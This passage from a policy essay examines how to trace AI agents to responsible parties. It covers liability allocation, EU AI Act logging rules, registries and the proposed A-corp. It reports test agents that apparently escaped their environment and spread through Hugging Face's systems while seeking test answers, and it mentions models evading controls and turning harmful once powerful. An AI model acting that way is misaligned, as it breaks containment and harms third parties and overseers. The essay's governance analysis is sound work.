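Chocron and colleagues argue that even skilled attackers often accept the risk of using a hosted model because it performs better. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against about 30 targets, and a lone operator who used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Such cases may be more likely to be discovered because vendors can see them, so they don't show how many attackers already run their own models.

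The advantage of hosted models may also shrink. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) predicted that many other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable as those in the July incident. The operator of such a model still needs powerful hardware. If the operator rents it, the cloud company will have an account and a payment record, but probably no log of the model's text to search for a marker.

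## Legal responsibility and access to identity records

A technical trace usually ends at an account or a key. Suppose a model's vendor finds the session that flooded an online shop with requests. The account has a name, an email address and a card number. But the card may be stolen, and even a genuine name doesn't settle who should pay for the shop's losses.

### From an account to a responsible party

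A vendor can link an account to a real person or company by checking customers' identities before giving them access, much as banks do. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this for approved security work. If a vendor checks only that a payment card works, its records may identify someone whose card was stolen.

Contracts can link the account holder to whoever was using the account. For example, a vendor can require a company that resells access to identify its own customers, keep records and hand those records over after an incident.

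Rules must also set out who is legally responsible for what. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, treat this as a separate question from identification. A court may decide that no human is liable for what an agent did, but it can't decide until someone has found the person in charge. Arbel and colleagues expect people to resist being found, because anyone who uses an agent risks a lawsuit if it goes wrong. Even honest users therefore have a reason to prefer agents that are hard to trace.

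### One flood of requests, four parties

In this invented case, a shopper asks a price-comparison company's agent to check the price of a camera constantly. The company, which is the operator, has set no limit on how many requests the agent can send. The agent uses an open-weight model that one company developed and another, the vendor, hosts. The agent starts hundreds of helpers, and the shop loses $40,000 in sales a day for five days. At the end of the second day, the vendor learns which account is responsible, but it doesn't suspend the account until the end of the fifth.

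| Party | What it controlled | What would strengthen the case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and the warnings in its documentation | Its tests had shown that the model ignores requests to slow down, and it told nobody |
| Vendor | Access to the hosted model | It had the shop's evidence and left the account open |
| Operator | The agent's instructions, tools and limits | A simple cap on requests would have prevented the flood |
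| User | The task | She meant to harm the shop, or had seen the effect and carried on |

The operator probably bears the most responsibility, because a cap would have prevented the whole $200,000 loss. The vendor could have prevented at most the $120,000 lost in the last three days. These amounts overlap, so the shop can't collect $320,000. In some countries, the shop could recover the full $200,000 from the operator, which could then seek a share from the vendor.

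The user asked the agent to check constantly but couldn't see the requests it sent. A court would view her differently if she had told it to take the shop offline. The developer is furthest from the harm, and the case against it depends mainly on what it knew.

The vendor's contract may require the operator to repay anything the vendor has to pay the shop. But the shop signed no contract with either of them, so those terms generally can't take away the shop's claim. The parties also hold different evidence. If the operator kept no log of the user's request, it will struggle to show that she asked for something it had forbidden.

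US law on employees offers a partial comparison. An employer is legally responsible for much of what employees do in their jobs, and for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising them. The victim can usually sue the employee too, but can't sue an AI agent, which has no legal existence and no money of its own. Legal scholars such as Jack Balkin have concluded that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among humans.

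### Legal duties to keep records

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the company that supplies such a system and the organisation that uses it to each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as recruitment, credit checks and critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't count on more time if the standards are late again.

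Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company could therefore introduce a recruitment agent in November 2027 and have no logging obligations under these articles until the agent's design changes significantly.

Many agents that could do serious damage may never be covered. The purchasing agent isn't in a listed area. Critical infrastructure is listed, but only for AI used as a safety component. The July amendment narrows "safety component" to systems meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so an agent that schedules a water utility's pumps to save electricity may not qualify as one. The Act's recitals also exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, which would probably exempt the utility's incident-response agent.

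The logs also do not have to identify an operator. Article 12 requires names only for remote biometric identification, where the log must identify the people who verified a match. Article 50, which has applied since August 2026, requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, but not to say whose it is.

The amendment gives the EU's AI Office more power to obtain evidence. The office can order companies under its supervision to keep data and documents, although such an order can't recover logs that were never made. It can also enter their premises and copy records. If a company refuses an inspection, the office can fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of refusal.

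Elsewhere, most of the documents on agents' identity are guidance or plans.

| Place | Document or project | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Agent standards initiative and identity project at the National Institute of Standards and Technology | How to identify agents and control what they may do | Standards work |
| California | SB 53 | Large developers' plans for catastrophic risks, including models that evade control | Law |
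| United Kingdom | National Cyber Security Centre advice | Deciding in advance who owns, approves, monitors and can stop an agent | Guidance |
| Singapore | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI | Tracking each agent and establishing who is accountable for it | Guidance |
| China | AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 | Logs of system and user activity | Framework |
| China | Agent Identity Code and Agent Identity Management | Identifiers, registration, credentials and authentication | National standards in development |

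California's law is binding but does not require agents to carry an identity. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, with an exception for evaluations. Lawyers could argue over whether that exception covers a hacking test whose agents left the test environment.

### Official responses to the July incident

Around 1 October 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes an inquiry that began with the Hugging Face intrusion and now covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks. Bonta argues that developers must ensure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, either during testing or after release. The duty during testing matters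 because the July agents were taking an internal test, so there was no customer to share responsibility.

Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* points out that the subpoena is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on its most advanced models unless a third party oversees it. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the US Federal Trade Commission would probably escalate its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to giving Bonta's office information and had notified the affected organisations.

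Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that the "creators" of AI should be liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*. In a CNBC interview quoted in The Blaze's *Bessent blames Sam Altman for OpenAI's rogue tech* (2026), he said humans were responsible, "not the AI", and blamed OpenAI's management.

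Bessent was talking about AI companies, not every organisation that deploys an agent. The distinction did not matter in July, because OpenAI had developed the models and was also running the agents. It would matter a lot in the camera case. If creators bore all liability, the shop could claim only against the developer, which had little control over the flood, and not against the operator, which forgot to set a limit.

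Bessent also said that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability. FedScoop reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety, while OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI. These requests are very different, because a waiver that let competitors discuss safety wouldn't necessarily reduce the damages a victim could recover.

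In the same week as the subpoena, the leaders of several large AI companies signed an accord with President Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary commitment to "robust internal controls". It may improve containment, but it gives victims only a weak basis for getting access to a company's records.

### A registered company run by agents

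Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of legal entity for agents. They begin with a fictional case set in 2030, in which a user lets an app speed up a slow home internet connection. The app's agent makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies and others built on an open-weight model. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Nobody claims the agent that authorised one of the connections, and the open-weight agents no longer exist.

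Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identity for linking each action to a responsible human. They don't think this is enough, because the user who tapped "yes" could hardly have prevented the intrusion. They also want "thick" identity, which distinguishes groups of AIs that act together with consistent goals, so that the law can penalise the right group and change its behaviour.

One proposal is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a party to lawsuits.

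1. A human owner registers the A-corp and gives its master key to an AI manager.
2. The manager issues narrower tokens to other agents, such as one that allows purchases of up to $100.
3. A bank or shop checks an agent's token against a public registry before dealing with it.
4. After an incident, investigators trace the token to the A-corp and then to its owner.

Anything an agent does with a valid token would count as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp couldn't blame a rogue agent. Thick identity is supposed to follow from the A-corp's need for money. Paying damages would leave it less to spend on computing power and its other aims. The AI manager therefore has a reason to share control only with agents with the same goals, and A-corps that share control carelessly eventually run out of money.

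Nobody has tested this mechanism. A careless A-corp might harm many people before its money ran out. The mechanism also depends on agents responding to the threat of losing funds. OpenAI's agents in July were looking for the answers to a test, and it isn't clear that a possible fine would have stopped them.

Owners would normally risk only what they had put into the A-corp. If an A-corp with $30,000 had caused the shop's $200,000 loss, the shop might recover 15% of it. Arbel and colleagues argue that courts could still pursue owners who gave an A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or directly ordered the harm. They chose limited liability partly to encourage people to register, and would accept stricter rules if limited liability worked badly.

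Other scholars object to the basic idea. Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly for crime. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl want responsibility to stay with people and the firms that deploy agents. An AI might also behave well while its A-corp grows rich, then turn harmful once it has enough power, or A-corps might gradually come to control much of the economy.

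Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can monitor and seize a registered entity's assets, and that a legal way to gain resources gives an AI less reason to go rogue. They also say voters could tax A-corps or keep them out of critical sectors. That assumes people would still have enough political power to do so, which is doubtful if the last objection is right.

A registry could link an agent's key to an ordinary company or a named person. This wouldn't require the most disputed part of the proposal, letting an AI control property.

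### The case against identifying every agent

Arbel and colleagues think registration should eventually be compulsory for agents that take significant actions in public. Market pressure can't protect a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, because the pedestrian never chose to deal with the AI. Businesses would have to check agents' credentials, and those that failed to might share liability for any harm the agents caused.

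People acting for themselves would face no new checks, but an agent acting for them would need credentials. Someone who can now read about an illness or compare lawyers without giving a name might lose that privacy by asking an agent to do it. A pharmacy, a law firm and a political website could combine their records of that person if the agent gave each of them the same identifier.

A central registry would be an obvious target for attackers. Moltbook has already leaked its users' tokens, and a national registry would hold far more sensitive information. Someone who copied it might learn which company's agents protect a power grid.

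Compliance would also burden small developers more. If it cost every company $20,000 a year, it would take 10% of revenue at a company earning $200,000, but only 0.01% at one earning $200 million. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a lighter version could cover only areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

Criminals could run an open-weight model on their own machines without registering it, or take over someone else's registered agent. Fewer services might deal with unregistered agents, but registration would probably affect the worst offenders least. It would help more with careless operators. Several of the incidents of 2026 involved agents run by well-known companies that weren't trying to hide from the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

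### Revealing a name only on request

A service often needs to know only that someone is answerable for an agent. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, in which the shop checks that the card is valid and the bank keeps the customer's identity confidential unless the law requires disclosure. Their own registry would have to change to work this way, because they also want changes of ownership recorded publicly, so anyone who saw an A-corp's number could look up its owner.

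An issuer could instead give an operator's agents a different pseudonym for each service, so that a shop couldn't compare its records with the pharmacy's. Only the issuer could connect the pseudonyms to a name.

The issuer is then the obvious target, so a system could divide access among three independent bodies and require any two to cooperate before revealing a name. Suppose each body has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least two suffer one is:

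3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

That compares with 5% for a single registry. The arrangement could also slow urgent requests. If each body were reachable 90% of the time, at least two of the three would be available about 97% of the time. Requiring all three would reduce that to 73%.

A victim often needs the agent to stop before it needs a name. In July, the agents had spread through Hugging Face's systems long before anyone identified their operator. Different requests could therefore have different rules, such as these:

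| Request | Who could make it | Target time | What the requester learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the operator or pause the agent | Anyone with evidence of harm | 30 minutes | Whether the holder acted |
| Keep the records | A victim at first; a court or investigator must confirm it within days | Same day | Whether records exist |
| Reveal the operator | A court, or police in an emergency with a court's review afterwards | Hours in an emergency; otherwise days | The operator's name and contact details |

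A false complaint could stop a harmless agent, so whoever holds the identity records should check the evidence and give the operator a quick way to object. Victims may also need a way to learn the operator's name without going through the police. In the United States, they can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a company to identify the account holder. The judge can then weigh the claim against the account holder's interest in staying anonymous.

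Requests are harder when they cross borders. The shop might be in Brazil, the vendor in the United States and the operator in Germany. The EU's 2023 e-evidence regulation, with a start date of 18 August 2026, shows how quickly a cross-border system could work. It lets authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to produce data for a criminal case within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. They can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days. The regulation covers cloud storage, but it is less clear whether it covers a company that only runs a model, because storing data has to be a defining part of the service.

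The Brazilian shop couldn't use that system directly, and Brazilian authorities would need an agreement with the country that holds the records. Arbel and colleagues propose that countries recognise each other's registries if they meet minimum standards. Recognising a registration is easier than accepting every request to reveal a name, since a government might want to identify a critic who uses an agent to publish. Before revealing a name, a country could require that the alleged conduct also be a crime under its own law and that a local judge check the request. These requirements would protect some critics but add days or weeks, so whoever holds the records should preserve them as soon as the request arrives.

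Faster access also makes impersonating the police more rewarding. Criminals have obtained customer data from technology companies by posing as officers with urgent requests. The holder of the records should confirm each request through a contact it already has, record who asked and why, and tell the operator once this would no longer harm the investigation.
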